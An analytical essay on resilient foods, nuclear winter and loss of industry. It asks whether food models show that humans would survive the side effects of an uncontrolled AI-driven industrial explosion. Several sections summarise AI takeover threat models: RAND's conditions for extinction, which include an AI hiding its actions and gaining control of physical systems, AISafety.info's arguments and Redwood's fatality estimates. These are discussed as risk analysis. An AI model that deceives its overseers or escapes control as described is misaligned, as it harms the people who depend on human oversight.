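# One-off shocks and continuing disruption in planning for food catastrophes

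## The food models and the objection from continuing growth

Resilient foods are foods that people could keep producing, or produce more of, after a catastrophe that cripples ordinary farming. Examples include seaweed, which grows fast and needs little light, crops that tolerate cold, such as potatoes, and protein from microbes that live on natural gas or hydrogen. The idea took shape in the 2010s, when the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce asked in their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* what the world would eat if harvests failed everywhere for several years. The world's grain stocks would run out within months. Storing several years' worth in advance would be very expensive and would raise grain prices, which would make hunger worse now. Denkenberger and Pearce therefore looked for ways to make food after the disaster.

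Researchers in this field plan mainly for two kinds of catastrophe. In an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, particles in the stratosphere dim the sun for years. The best-studied case is nuclear winter, in which the particles are soot from burning cities, but a very large volcanic eruption could have a similar effect. In a loss of industry, electricity and factories fail worldwide but sunlight is unaffected. For nuclear winter, the models suggest that resilient foods could feed much of humanity until the soot clears, if countries act quickly and keep trading.

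That result bears on a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers think AI and robots may one day build more robots and factories without human labour, so that physical production grows very fast. They call this an industrial explosion. No such economy exists. If one came about and slipped out of human control, its mines, factories and power plants could ruin the conditions people live in, even if no machine aimed to hurt anyone. The debate is about whether some people would survive those side effects.

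### From nuclear winter to AI

The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. With resilient foods, much of humanity could eat through a nuclear winter.
2. Nuclear winter is among the worst shocks known.
3. So the side effects of an AI-run economy would leave survivors.

The food models could be far too optimistic and the conclusion might still hold, because the models concern billions of people and the conclusion depends on only some thousands surviving. If a disaster killed 99.99 per cent of the eight billion people alive, 800,000 would remain.

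The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3, which depends on the unstated premise that AI's side effects would be no harder to live through than a nuclear winter. Ranking disasters by how bad they are at their worst doesn't establish this, because people can survive a terrible shortage that ends after some years but not a milder one that never ends or gets a little worse every year.

### How hard it is to kill everyone

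The belief that humans are hard to wipe out is older and broader than the food models. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued for it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", whom it described in announcing the tournament report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, as people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

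Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, collected what the teams wrote about AI. One team held that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult" and that an AI would have to make extinction its explicit goal. Another pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. Even an AI trying to turn the world into paperclips, the standard example of a machine with a single absurd goal, would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material. One team compared remote peoples to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because neither could threaten it.

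Nearly all of this concerns deliberate killing, which requires finding and pursuing people. A change in the air or the climate reaches an island village without anyone having to look for it. A few participants saw this difference. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined an AI that cooled the planet because computers run better in the cold.

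The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar reasoning about geography in a nuclear war. A war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and the Arctic tundra and small Pacific islands would be unlikely targets. Forecasters also disagreed about how bad a nuclear winter would be, and some doubted that even a global nuclear war would cause one, so part of their confidence that there would be survivors came from doubt about the winter itself. The food models assume that the winter happens, so they support the same conclusion on different grounds.

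The median forecasts for 2100 show how participants compared the two dangers. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe.

| Danger | Forecasters | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 humans left | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | about 1 in 15 |
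| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. Dividing one median by another is a crude way to estimate how likely each catastrophe is to end in extinction, but the gap is wide. The superforecasters, whose argument supports the hopeful inference, thought an AI catastrophe less likely than a nuclear one to leave survivors.

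It is unclear how reliable these numbers are. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. This encourages people to learn the prevailing opinion, which may be wrong. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. However, both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all, according to the institute's *What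 did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* That is a reason to distrust their views on when powerful AI might arrive, but it doesn't affect the argument about islands and deserts.

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that became known for its work on nuclear strategy in the Cold War, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. A scenario counted as extinction only if every human died, so the collapse of civilisation was not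 enough.

Nuclear war failed that test. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most flammable material, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Vermeer judges that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter together would most likely not cause extinction.

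The RAND team's conclusion about the atmosphere depended on the scenario. Ordinary greenhouse warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, at the poles if necessary. A much stronger change that persisted for centuries could leave no habitable place on Earth. The two cases differ in strength as well as duration, so the comparison cannot show that duration alone determines who survives. But it still weakens the hopeful argument, since the team described a scenario that would be worse than nuclear winter partly because it would persist.

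But Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating once humans could no longer support it. If he is right, side effects alone would not cause human extinction. However, his conditions assume that people still run and monitor industry, and the RAND team did not model an economy that had developed outside human control. In such an economy, an AI would have much less need for secrecy because people would no longer be overseeing it.

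In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replies that people who had lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI would not need to act quickly. A village that escaped notice for ten years would still have to survive all the decades after that. The tournament's follow-up survey offers slight support for this. Among superforecasters who answered it, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, was 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6 to 7 per cent.

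### The reply: no blast radius

AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who answer common questions about AI risk, directly answers the tournament's argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* They grant that many people would survive a nuclear war, and that an AI in control of the world might leave remote groups alone as long as nobody there began to rebuild civilisation. But they object that those groups would still have to live with the effects of everything else the AI did. A superintelligence with no rival could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than any economy has grown so far. AISafety.info suggests thinking of it as a technological civilisation in its own right. A bomb's damage is limited by its blast radius and a pandemic's spread by antibodies, but a civilisation's growth could continue until it reached the limits of the solar system's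 matter and energy, far beyond anything humans could tolerate.

A nuclear war burns its fuel once. The soot spreads and then falls out of the atmosphere, and nothing replaces it, so survivors need only outlast it. An industrial explosion, by contrast, would produce mines, power plants and factories that would be used to make still more of them, and the damage would grow as industry grew.

AISafety.info also argues that a superintelligence would push the world towards whatever state it preferred, and that most possible states have no people in them. The conditions that suit humans would not be the most useful ones for its projects either. It might capture all the sun's energy, or cover the land with data centres and factories whose waste heat scorched the surface. It might instead chill the planet to make computing more efficient, or take it apart for raw material. The argument does not depend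 on which of these would happen, because people can live only in a narrow band of conditions and an AI would have no reason to keep the planet within it.

It is hard to dispute that the Earth would become unlivable long before industry had used up its rock or the sun's light. But the existence of such a distant limit does not prove that growth would reach it, or would do so on this planet. One tournament team asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth when far more resources are available elsewhere. Sparing people might also take few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could command, so even a faint concern for humans might be enough to make it do so. The exception is an impatient AI that would lose much more than a millionth of what it valued if it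 delayed by a month. Faint concern would not hold back its expansion, and a large share of humanity could die.

Both sides are arguing about a hypothetical AI economy that nobody controls or restrains. AISafety.info lists the ways the question might never arise: people might not build a superintelligence, or they might give it human values, keep it under control, or stop it partway through a takeover. The superintelligence might also come to care about humans a little, perhaps through some kind of deal. The reply applies only if none of these happens, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

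### Four ways for a disruption to develop

Ecologists have had words for part of the difference since 1984, when Bender, Case and Gilpin distinguished two ways of disturbing a community of species in an experiment. In a pulse, the experimenter changes the numbers of a species once, for instance by taking half the snails out of a rock pool, and watches the community return to its old state. In a press, the experimenter keeps the snails out until the other species settle at new numbers. A pulse shows the direct effects of one species on another, while a press mixes these with indirect effects, because the algae have time to respond to the missing snails, and other animals to the algae. Bender and colleagues urged particular caution in interpreting press experiments, especially where researchers had lumped species together or left some out. Seeing the pool recover from a pulse is not enough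 to predict how it would respond to a press.

The distinction needs extending for food and AI because neither term fits a disturbance that keeps growing. Let D be the size of the disruption, t the time since it began or peaked, and D₀ its size at t = 0.

A fading shock peaks and then declines towards the old conditions. For example, if snow blocks the only road to a village, the villagers have to make their stored food last until the snow thaws. If the disruption shrinks by the same proportion each year, then D = D₀ · e^(−t/τ), where D is the disruption t years after the peak, D₀ is the disruption at the peak, and τ is the number of years it takes to fall to about 37 per cent of D₀.

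In a lasting shift, conditions move to a new level and stay there, so D = D₀ from then on. For example, the bridge on the village road collapses and nobody rebuilds it. Full cupboards only delay the shortage, so the villagers need another way to get food. Once they find one, they can keep using it.

Escalating disruption keeps growing. If it grows by steady steps of size r, then D = r · t, as when the water in the village well sinks by ten centimetres a year. No single round of digging solves this, but a household that can dig ten centimetres every year will keep its water, at least until it strikes rock.

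Escalation by repeated doubling follows D = D₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. Duckweed that doubles every three days covers only an eighth of a pond nine days before it covers the whole surface. Raking out the same area each day can control the weed while the patch is small, but it fails later because each doubling adds as much weed as was already there. A second pond of the same size would give the weed room for three more days.

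## Nuclear winter: a shock that peaks and fades

Most of the food models behind the hopeful argument start from the same hypothetical war. Russia and the United States explode 4,400 warheads over cities, each as powerful as 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and the firestorms send 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes, of soot into the upper atmosphere. The effect on people far from the explosions depends on how cold and dark the world becomes and how long the soot stays up.

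### The climate year by year

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, simulated this war with a climate model that extends from the ground to 140 kilometres up. They released the soot over the two countries during one week in May, at roughly the height where airliners fly, and tracked the simulated climate for twenty years.

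Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. In the simulation, some of it climbs to about 80 kilometres, where rain cannot remove it. After a week the soot has spread through most of the Northern Hemisphere, and after two weeks it is drifting into the Southern Hemisphere.

For the first six months the ground gets only 30 to 40 per cent of its normal sunlight. In Iowa, in the American maize belt, temperatures drop below freezing within a week, and over the next two years the daily minimum rises above freezing just once. One year after the war the world is 9.5°C colder on average. It is coldest about two years after the war, some time after sunlight was weakest, because the oceans store a lot of heat and lose it slowly. The interiors of North America and Eurasia are at least 20°C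 colder than normal for up to three summers. Rainfall is lowest about three and a half years after the war, at 58 per cent below normal.

Recovery is just as uneven. Iowa's nights do not stay reliably above freezing until the third summer. Sunlight remains below 40 per cent of normal for three years and takes about ten years to recover fully. In the sixth year the world is still about 6°C colder than before, and the Asian summer monsoon does not return for at least seven years.

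The amount of soot roughly follows the formula for a fading shock, and Coupe and colleagues give τ as 3.5 years. Starting from 150 Tg, the formula would leave 8.6 Tg after ten years. In the simulation, less than 2 Tg remains because the particles stick together and, after the second year, become heavy enough to fall faster. In a 2007 simulation that kept all the particles at one small size, τ was 4.6 years and 19 Tg was still in the air after ten years. How long a nuclear winter lasts therefore depends partly on how quickly soot clumps.

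Even in the newer simulation, the climate does not fully recover. The world stays 0.5 to 1°C colder for up to fifteen years after the war because the oceans have cooled and sea ice has spread. According to the study, the climate may have settled into a new, colder state. This difference is small compared with the cooling of more than 9°C, so nuclear winter still counts as a fading shock, though it may leave a slight lasting change.

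### What newer research changes

The US Congress ordered a review of this research, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee examined each step from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, the climate and the food supply, without running its own simulations. It stressed that uncertainty accumulates with each step. In its view, the largest gaps in knowledge are about the fires and their smoke, and about how people and economies would react.

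The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the 150 Tg case. The committee also thinks a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Both points suggest that 150 Tg is a high figure. Scientists also disagree about how much soot a given war would produce, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of human extinction, cites one modelling team that expects less soot and a milder outcome. However, the National Academies warn that the cooling could last for decades after the smoke has gone, because the oceans respond slowly. The shock may therefore have a lower peak than in the standard case but take longer to fade.

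As sunlight returns, crops are exposed to more ultraviolet light because the hot soot has destroyed much of the ozone layer, which normally blocks the most harmful wavelengths. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025) simulates world maize harvests, including the effects of this ozone loss. It uses maize to represent farming in general because of the crop's importance to the world's food supply, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. Annual production falls by 7 per cent after a small regional war with 5 Tg of soot and by 80 per cent in the 150 Tg case. Recovery takes 7 to 12 years. Ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war and can reduce the annual harvest by a further 7 per cent. It probably peaks late because thick soot also blocks ultraviolet light, so plants are exposed only as the sky clears.

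A loss of 7 per cent is small compared with 80, but it comes when survivors may have used up their reserves and be counting on better harvests. Darkness, cold, drought and ultraviolet light each peak in a different year, so a plan that prepares only for the coldest year would miss some of these hazards.

In the same simulation, farmers need to adapt more than once as the shock peaks and fades. Some types of maize ripen quickly and suit short, cold summers, while slower types yield more when it is warm. If farmers keep switching types as temperatures fall and rise again, they harvest 10 per cent more over the recovery period than if they never switch. But each switch requires seed that someone has already grown and stored. The researchers expect seed to be a bottleneck, and think they and others may have underestimated the losses. They propose regional kits of seed and equipment, suited to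 a range of climates, to help farmers until normal supplies return.

### How the food model works

The most important model for the hopeful argument is in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), which Denkenberger co-wrote. The paper estimates how many people the world could feed in the climate of the 150 Tg case. It starts from earlier research on how far each country's harvests, pastures and fish catches would fall. That research estimated that world crop production would fall by 89 per cent and that 75 per cent of humanity would starve.

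The model covers 120 months. For each month, it includes the food that farms, fisheries and factories could supply, as well as food stocks, animal feed and waste. It sets each person's need at 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) a day, the recommended minimum, and does not account for fat or protein.

To decide when people eat what, the authors use linear optimisation, a standard method for finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Stripped to its core, the problem looks like this. Let N be the food everyone needs in a month, hₘ the food that becomes available in month m, eₘ the food people eat that month, and sₘ the stock left at the end of it. Then

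sₘ = sₘ₋₁ + hₘ − eₘ, with sₘ never below zero,

eₘ ≥ z · N in every month.

The computer looks for the plan with the largest z, the share of need met in the worst month. It moves food from good months to bad ones until the worst month can't be improved. It would never choose a plan that feeds everyone for three years and nobody in the fourth, because z would be zero. Further rounds of optimisation then choose among the plans that tie for the largest z, for example by selecting ordinary crops over seaweed.

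A result of 51 per cent means that 51 per cent of people could eat 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month while the rest received nothing, not that everyone would live on half rations. The paper treats each figure as an upper limit on the share of people who would survive the famine.

If food trade continues, a single calculation covers the whole world. If trade stops, each country has a separate calculation, and the overall result is a population-weighted average. Each country's result is capped at 100 per cent because it cannot export its surplus to feed people elsewhere.

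### What the measures achieve

The measures are added one after another. "Simple adaptations" are changes that high prices would probably bring about even without a plan. Producers stop making biofuel from food crops after six months, farmers stop feeding edible crops to animals after twelve, and waste falls from 24–29 per cent of production to 6–10 per cent. Under rationing, people save stored food and meat for the coldest years. When humans are given priority, no edible crops go to animals or biofuel if people would go short as a result, and farmers stop breeding most livestock. The final step adds resilient foods.

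| Measures in place | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | — |
| Simple adaptations | 29% | 52% |
| Simple adaptations and rationing | 37% | — |
| The same, with priority for humans | 51% | 69% |
| The same, with resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

For comparison, the model gives 116 per cent for the world as it was in 2020. The figure falls to 94 per cent in the same climate if there is no food trade and countries take the measures that lead to 51 per cent in the table. So some countries could not feed themselves without food imports even in a normal year.

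Much of the improvement comes from food the world already grows. In 2020 it produced about 5,600 kcal of edible food per person per day, more than twice the minimum a person needs. Animals ate about 2,000 kcal of that, and about 800 went into biofuel. Meat, milk and eggs return only a fraction of the calories in the feed, so people get many more calories by eating the crops themselves.

The resilient foods add 17 percentage points without trade, and each contributes between 2 and 6. Cool-tolerant crops such as potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed replace some of the maize and rice. If a region's harvest has fallen to a fraction y of normal, the model assumes that these crops raise it to y^0.8. In the coldest year this raises the world harvest from 11 to 17 per cent of normal, but it doesn't help regions that can grow nothing. Cheap plastic greenhouses cover up to 13 per cent of cropland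 and produce about 44 per cent more than the open fields around them. The model caps seaweed at 10 per cent of the calories people eat, since larger amounts are hard to digest and contain too much iodine.

Two-thirds of the world's paper mills switch to turning wood and other plant fibre into sugar, and new factories make microbial protein from natural gas. These factory foods matter most outside the tropics, where the ground freezes and many countries can hardly farm.

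Trade makes a bigger difference than any single new food. It adds 23 points with simple adaptations alone and 41 once resilient foods are available. The gain is probably larger with resilient foods because some countries could produce much more of them than others. A country with a long coast would soon have more seaweed than its people could eat, and its inland neighbours could use the rest.

### Why the authors call it a best case

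Rivers and colleagues say that their analysis "can be seen as a best case response". They wanted to know whether the world could produce enough food in principle, so they left out many things that would go wrong. In the model, nobody dies in the explosions, the war does not continue, and there are no food riots, mass migrations or hoarding. Money and banks still work, frost does not burst water pipes, and the power grid, ports and telephones survive.

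The authors also assume that trade in goods other than food continues, even in the runs where food trade stops. Farms therefore still receive seed, fertiliser and pesticides, without which harvests would fall sharply even with normal sunlight. The resilient-food results depend on prior spending of $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants.

A few of the paper's omissions make its results too pessimistic. It does not count mushrooms, insects or several other possible foods, and it assumes that farmers would not plough new land. It also does not account for deaths leaving fewer people to feed. But these omissions matter much less than the optimistic assumption that banks and paper mills would still work after a nuclear war.

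The 109 per cent figure needs particular caution because it depends on food trade continuing, and the authors think most trade would stop unless governments had agreed beforehand to keep it going. Countries banned food exports during the rice price crisis of 2007–08, at the start of the Covid pandemic in 2020 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, all far smaller shocks than a nuclear winter. A few large exporters could set off a chain of bans. The authors hope resilient foods would make this less likely, because countries with more food have less reason to keep it at home.

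The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, where most of the authors work, paid for the study. They are not neutral about whether preparation is worthwhile, but they state these limits plainly.

Even the lowest figure, 15 per cent, is more than a billion people, far more than the hopeful argument requires. It is harder to say whether the model's results would hold if conditions did not improve.

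### Where the calculation relies on recovery

Rivers and colleagues estimate that at the beginning of May the world has enough grain, sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil stored to feed everyone at the minimum level for about twelve months, before accounting for waste. Without rationing, people in the model can eat this food only in the first year. With rationing, they can eat it in any of the 120 months, and the optimisation spreads it to raise food consumption in the worst months as much as possible.

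How much twelve months of food helps depends on how long the shortage lasts. In one of the runs with trade, supply is at its lowest for the first 53 months. Spread evenly over that period, the food would cover 23 per cent of need each month. It would cover 10 per cent if spread over ten years and 2 per cent over fifty.

The optimisation also starts with all ten years of harvests known. Real governments would not know in the first autumn whether to save food for three more winters or for eight. If they saved for too few, they would run out, and if they saved for too many, people would starve while food was still in storage. Countries normally keep a reserve in case the next harvest is also poor. Leaving that reserve untouched lowers the result with rationing from 37 to 28 per cent.

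When farmers stop breeding pigs and cattle for meat, the existing animals become a store of food that people can eat once. Slaughterhouses can work only about 10 per cent faster than usual, so slaughtering the animals takes time, and people have to dry, salt or can the meat to keep it for the coldest years. Running down the herds makes sense if pastures will recover and farmers can breed new animals from those that remain. Smaller herds also free up feed from every harvest, which would help in a long crisis as well as a short one.

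New food production also has to arrive in time for the worst years. Work on seaweed farms begins after one month, and work on greenhouses and food factories after two. Better-chosen crops take ten months to affect the harvest. Seaweed farms would need around 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times what the world made in 2016. The depth and date of the low point are already set in the model. Once new production has caught up, harvests begin to recover and the food shortfall shrinks even if nothing more is built.

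Some countries would still run short of food before the new foods arrived in quantity. Nigeria, for example, harvests late in the year and has small stocks, so without trade many people there would starve in the first six months.

The expected recovery makes the model too cautious in one respect. The model includes no new protein factories after month 33, although engineers could keep building them, because an expensive factory has to run for enough years to repay its cost. If the cold were going to stay, later factories would have time to repay theirs, and the world could keep adding capacity. A lasting shift would therefore make stocks less useful but give people more reason to build factories.

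The calculation covers ten years because these include the lowest harvests, and the main charts show only the first six because those matter most for survival. This is sensible for a shock that fades. But the calculation ignores hunger in year eleven, so it gives no value to food saved for that year. A plan that uses up all stored food by month 120 is sound only if the fields are producing again by then.

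The published results suggest that, without trade, roughly a quarter of the gain from all the measures depends on moving food from one year to another. Together, the measures raise the share of need met by 53 percentage points. Rationing adds 8 of these directly. It adds about 6 more by making resilient foods more useful, since they add 17 points with rationing and 11 without it. That makes about 14 of the 53 points. These figures are only approximate because the steps affect one another, and the true share is probably somewhat larger than a quarter because the step that gives priority to humans includes eating the herds.

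Most of the remaining gain comes from measures that increase what people can eat every month: wasting less, eating crops instead of feeding them to animals, planting potatoes where maize would fail, and making food in factories. These could continue as long as the conditions they depend on lasted. If the world stayed at its coldest point, with industry intact, they might still keep a large number of people alive. The food model therefore gives some support for thinking people could survive a lasting shift, though nobody designed it to test one. It gives much less support for thinking they could survive a disruption that keeps growing, because potatoes tolerate only so much cold and each measure helps by a limited amount.

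### An illustration with invented numbers

An example shows why the time course matters. Suppose that in a fading shock the world produces 60 per cent of the food it needs in the first year, then 30, 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and 100 per cent from the sixth year on. In a second scenario, production starts at 90 per cent and falls by ten percentage points every year. The table shows the cumulative shortfall, measured in years of full supply.

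| Year | Fading shock: production | Total shortfall so far | Steady decline: production | Total shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 years | 90% | 0.1 years |
| 2 | 30% | 1.1 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.8 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.3 | 60% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 2.5 | 40% | 2.1 |
| 7 | 100% | 2.5 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 100% | 2.5 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 9 | 100% | 2.5 | 10% | 4.5 |
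| 10 | 100% | 2.5 | 0% | 5.5 |

The fading shock looks far worse at first, with a cumulative shortfall after two years almost four times that of the steady decline. But its total shortfall stops growing at 2.5 years of food, so a stock of that size would feed everyone throughout. In the steady decline, the same stock would run out during the seventh year, and a stock twice as large would last only until the tenth. The cumulative shortfall after n years of steady decline is n(n + 1)/20 years of food, up to the tenth year, when production reaches zero. After that, the shortfall grows by a full year of food every year.

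A mild but lasting drop in production would also exhaust the stock. If production fell to 80 per cent of need and stayed there, the shortage would never be as severe as in the worst years of the fading shock, but a stock of 2.5 years of food would run out after twelve and a half years.

If people also find a new source of food that supplies 30 per cent of need each year from the start, the total shortfall in the fading shock drops from 2.5 years of food to 1.1, not far above what the world keeps in store. In the lasting shift the shortage disappears, because production at 80 per cent of need plus the new 30 per cent is more than 100 per cent. In the steady decline, production stays sufficient for three years, and the shortage begins in the fourth year as it would have begun in the first without the new source.

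## Loss of industry: a shift that may not fade

The researchers who plan for nuclear winter also study the loss of industry, which they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. This catastrophe does not fade on its own. The weather stays normal, but farmers can't get anything they used to buy from factories until somebody rebuilds the electric grid.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible causes of a loss of industry. A nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere would not immediately harm people, but its electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the whole contiguous United States, and several such explosions could cause a global failure. A severe solar storm could burn out large transformers. Hackers could attack many grids at once. In a pandemic far deadlier than Covid, the grid could break down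 for lack of maintenance because too many people stayed away from work.

### How a power failure reaches the farm

Factories would stop making nitrogen fertiliser at once. The world's yearly surplus of about 14 million tonnes of nitrogen would cover roughly an eighth of the 119 million or so tonnes it uses in a year. Moersdorf and colleagues found no figures for pesticide stocks and assumed a similar share.

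Fuel would last longer. Farming uses the equivalent of about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and stored diesel comes to about 147 million. If farms had first claim on it, tractors and harvesters could run for a year or slightly more. After that, farmers would have to work with hand tools and animals.

Irrigation would fail immediately wherever it depends on powered pumps. Farmers irrigate only about a fifth of the world's cultivated land, but that land produces about 40 per cent of the food.

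Manure could replace only a little of the missing fertiliser. The study assumes that people would slaughter most livestock to save food and keep only the cattle they needed for ploughing, about one animal for every five hectares. Each animal would excrete around 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, which is 8 kilograms per hectare.

Seed is another problem. Most maize grows from hybrid seed, which companies breed to yield well for one season, so farmers buy new seed every year. Seed saved from the harvest may yield poorly. Older local varieties cope better without fertiliser, but there may not be enough of their seed to plant all of today's cropland.

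### The first year and the years after

To estimate the losses, Moersdorf and colleagues compared places that farm differently today. They divided the world into cells about nine kilometres across and collected data on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. For each crop they fitted a statistical model to 80 per cent of the cells and tested it on the rest. The model has the form

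ln Y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where Y is the expected yield, each x is an input or a growing condition, and each β is the estimated strength of its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40 per cent and losing machinery cut it by 30, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. The researchers then reduced the inputs in every cell to what would remain after the catastrophe and calculated the new yields.

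| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in every later year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they take nitrogen from the air and the tractors are still running. The later loss of rice is probably larger than the small change shown in the table, because the model estimates that rice yields rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides. The researchers did not expect this result and think it may come from mismatched data.

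Yields fall most in the regions that use the most inputs. In Africa they fall by about 26 per cent, with little difference between the first year and later ones. In Europe the loss grows from about 25 per cent in the first year to about 44 per cent in later years, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 per cent.

These figures probably understate the damage. The model's estimates of farming without inputs are based on farmers who already work that way and have the tools, seed and skill to do it. A wheat grower in Kansas would have to acquire all three within a year, along with cattle trained to pull a plough. In an earlier paper, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016), Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues expected yields to fall to pre-industrial levels, which Moersdorf and colleagues put at about 60 per cent below today's.

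### Why the loss could last

In the first year, farmers are still using stocks that industry made before it stopped. After that, the stocks are gone and nothing in the model replaces them, so the second column of the table applies to every later year. The disruption therefore rises for a year and then stays at its new level.

How long yields would stay low depends on whether people can repair the grid. Soot falls out of the stratosphere on its own, but a grid needs new transformers. Many are custom-built, and each takes 12 to 24 months to make even when the factories have power. Engineers might restore electricity within a few years after a solar storm. If they could not, yields would stay low.

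Stored food helps people hold out for better harvests in a nuclear winter, whereas stored diesel gives them time to change how they farm after a loss of industry. While the tractors still run, people can build carts and hand tools, train animals, set up communications that don't need the grid, and work out crop rotations that control pests and restore nutrients to the soil.

### Which foods suit which catastrophe

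García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, review the foods that researchers have proposed for both kinds of catastrophe. Florian Jehn, who worked on the crop study, explains how the two differ in *Resilient foods* (2024). Dimmed sunlight reduces the energy reaching fields, so people need foods that grow in weak light or get their energy from another source. A loss of industry doesn't affect sunlight but takes away fertiliser, pesticides and eventually fuel, so people need foods they can produce with simple means.

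| Food | Dimmed sunlight | Lost industry | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein from microbes fed on natural gas | Suitable | Unsuitable | Needs no sunlight, but needs gas supplies and powered reactors |
| Sugar from wood | Suitable | Unsuitable | Needs paper mills or similar factories |
| Ordinary crops grown with legumes, manure and hand tools | Mostly unsuitable | Suitable | Needs normal warmth and light |
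| Seaweed | Suitable | Suitable | Grows in weak light on ropes, with buoys, anchors and boats |
| Protein pressed from leaves | Suitable | Suitable | Needs only grinding, heating and drying |
| Mushrooms | Suitable | Suitable in small amounts | Grow in the dark on dead wood |

Simple greenhouses are harder to assign to one type of catastrophe. Jehn lists them only as a food source after a loss of industry. The review and the nuclear winter model also include them as a response to dimmed sunlight, though according to the review, the plastic might block too much of the remaining light. The plastic comes from factories, so after a loss of industry people could build only as many greenhouses as their existing sheeting would cover.

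García Martínez and colleagues sort the foods by how much each catastrophe would reduce yields. They leave out cost and how fast production could grow, both of which matter a great deal. Koreans have farmed seaweed since the 1600s, at first on bamboo frames, so it doesn't require modern industry. But the rapid expansion in the nuclear winter plans depends on synthetic rope. Mushrooms are easy to grow, yet the 44 million tonnes the world harvested in 2021 would supply only about 0.2 per cent of the calories humanity needs. Leaf protein tastes bitter and takes a lot of labour to produce.

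### Losing sunlight and industry together

A full-scale nuclear war might do both kinds of damage, since bombs and electromagnetic pulses could disable industry while soot dimmed the sun. It would then be too cold for ordinary crops, and there would be no power to produce the foods in the first two rows of the table. By the review's estimates, working factories could produce nearly three times the calories humanity needs by turning all the natural gas the world produces into microbial protein, and could meet the full requirement again by turning all its harvested wood and crop residues into sugar.

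According to García Martínez and colleagues, people in this situation could do little except waste less food, eat crops they now feed to animals, and produce foods that need only simple technology. Many foods that can be produced without sunlight require industry, so they could not be produced if a disruption removed both. People could also lose the use of factories that were still running, for instance if a hypothetical AI economy used up the energy and materials.

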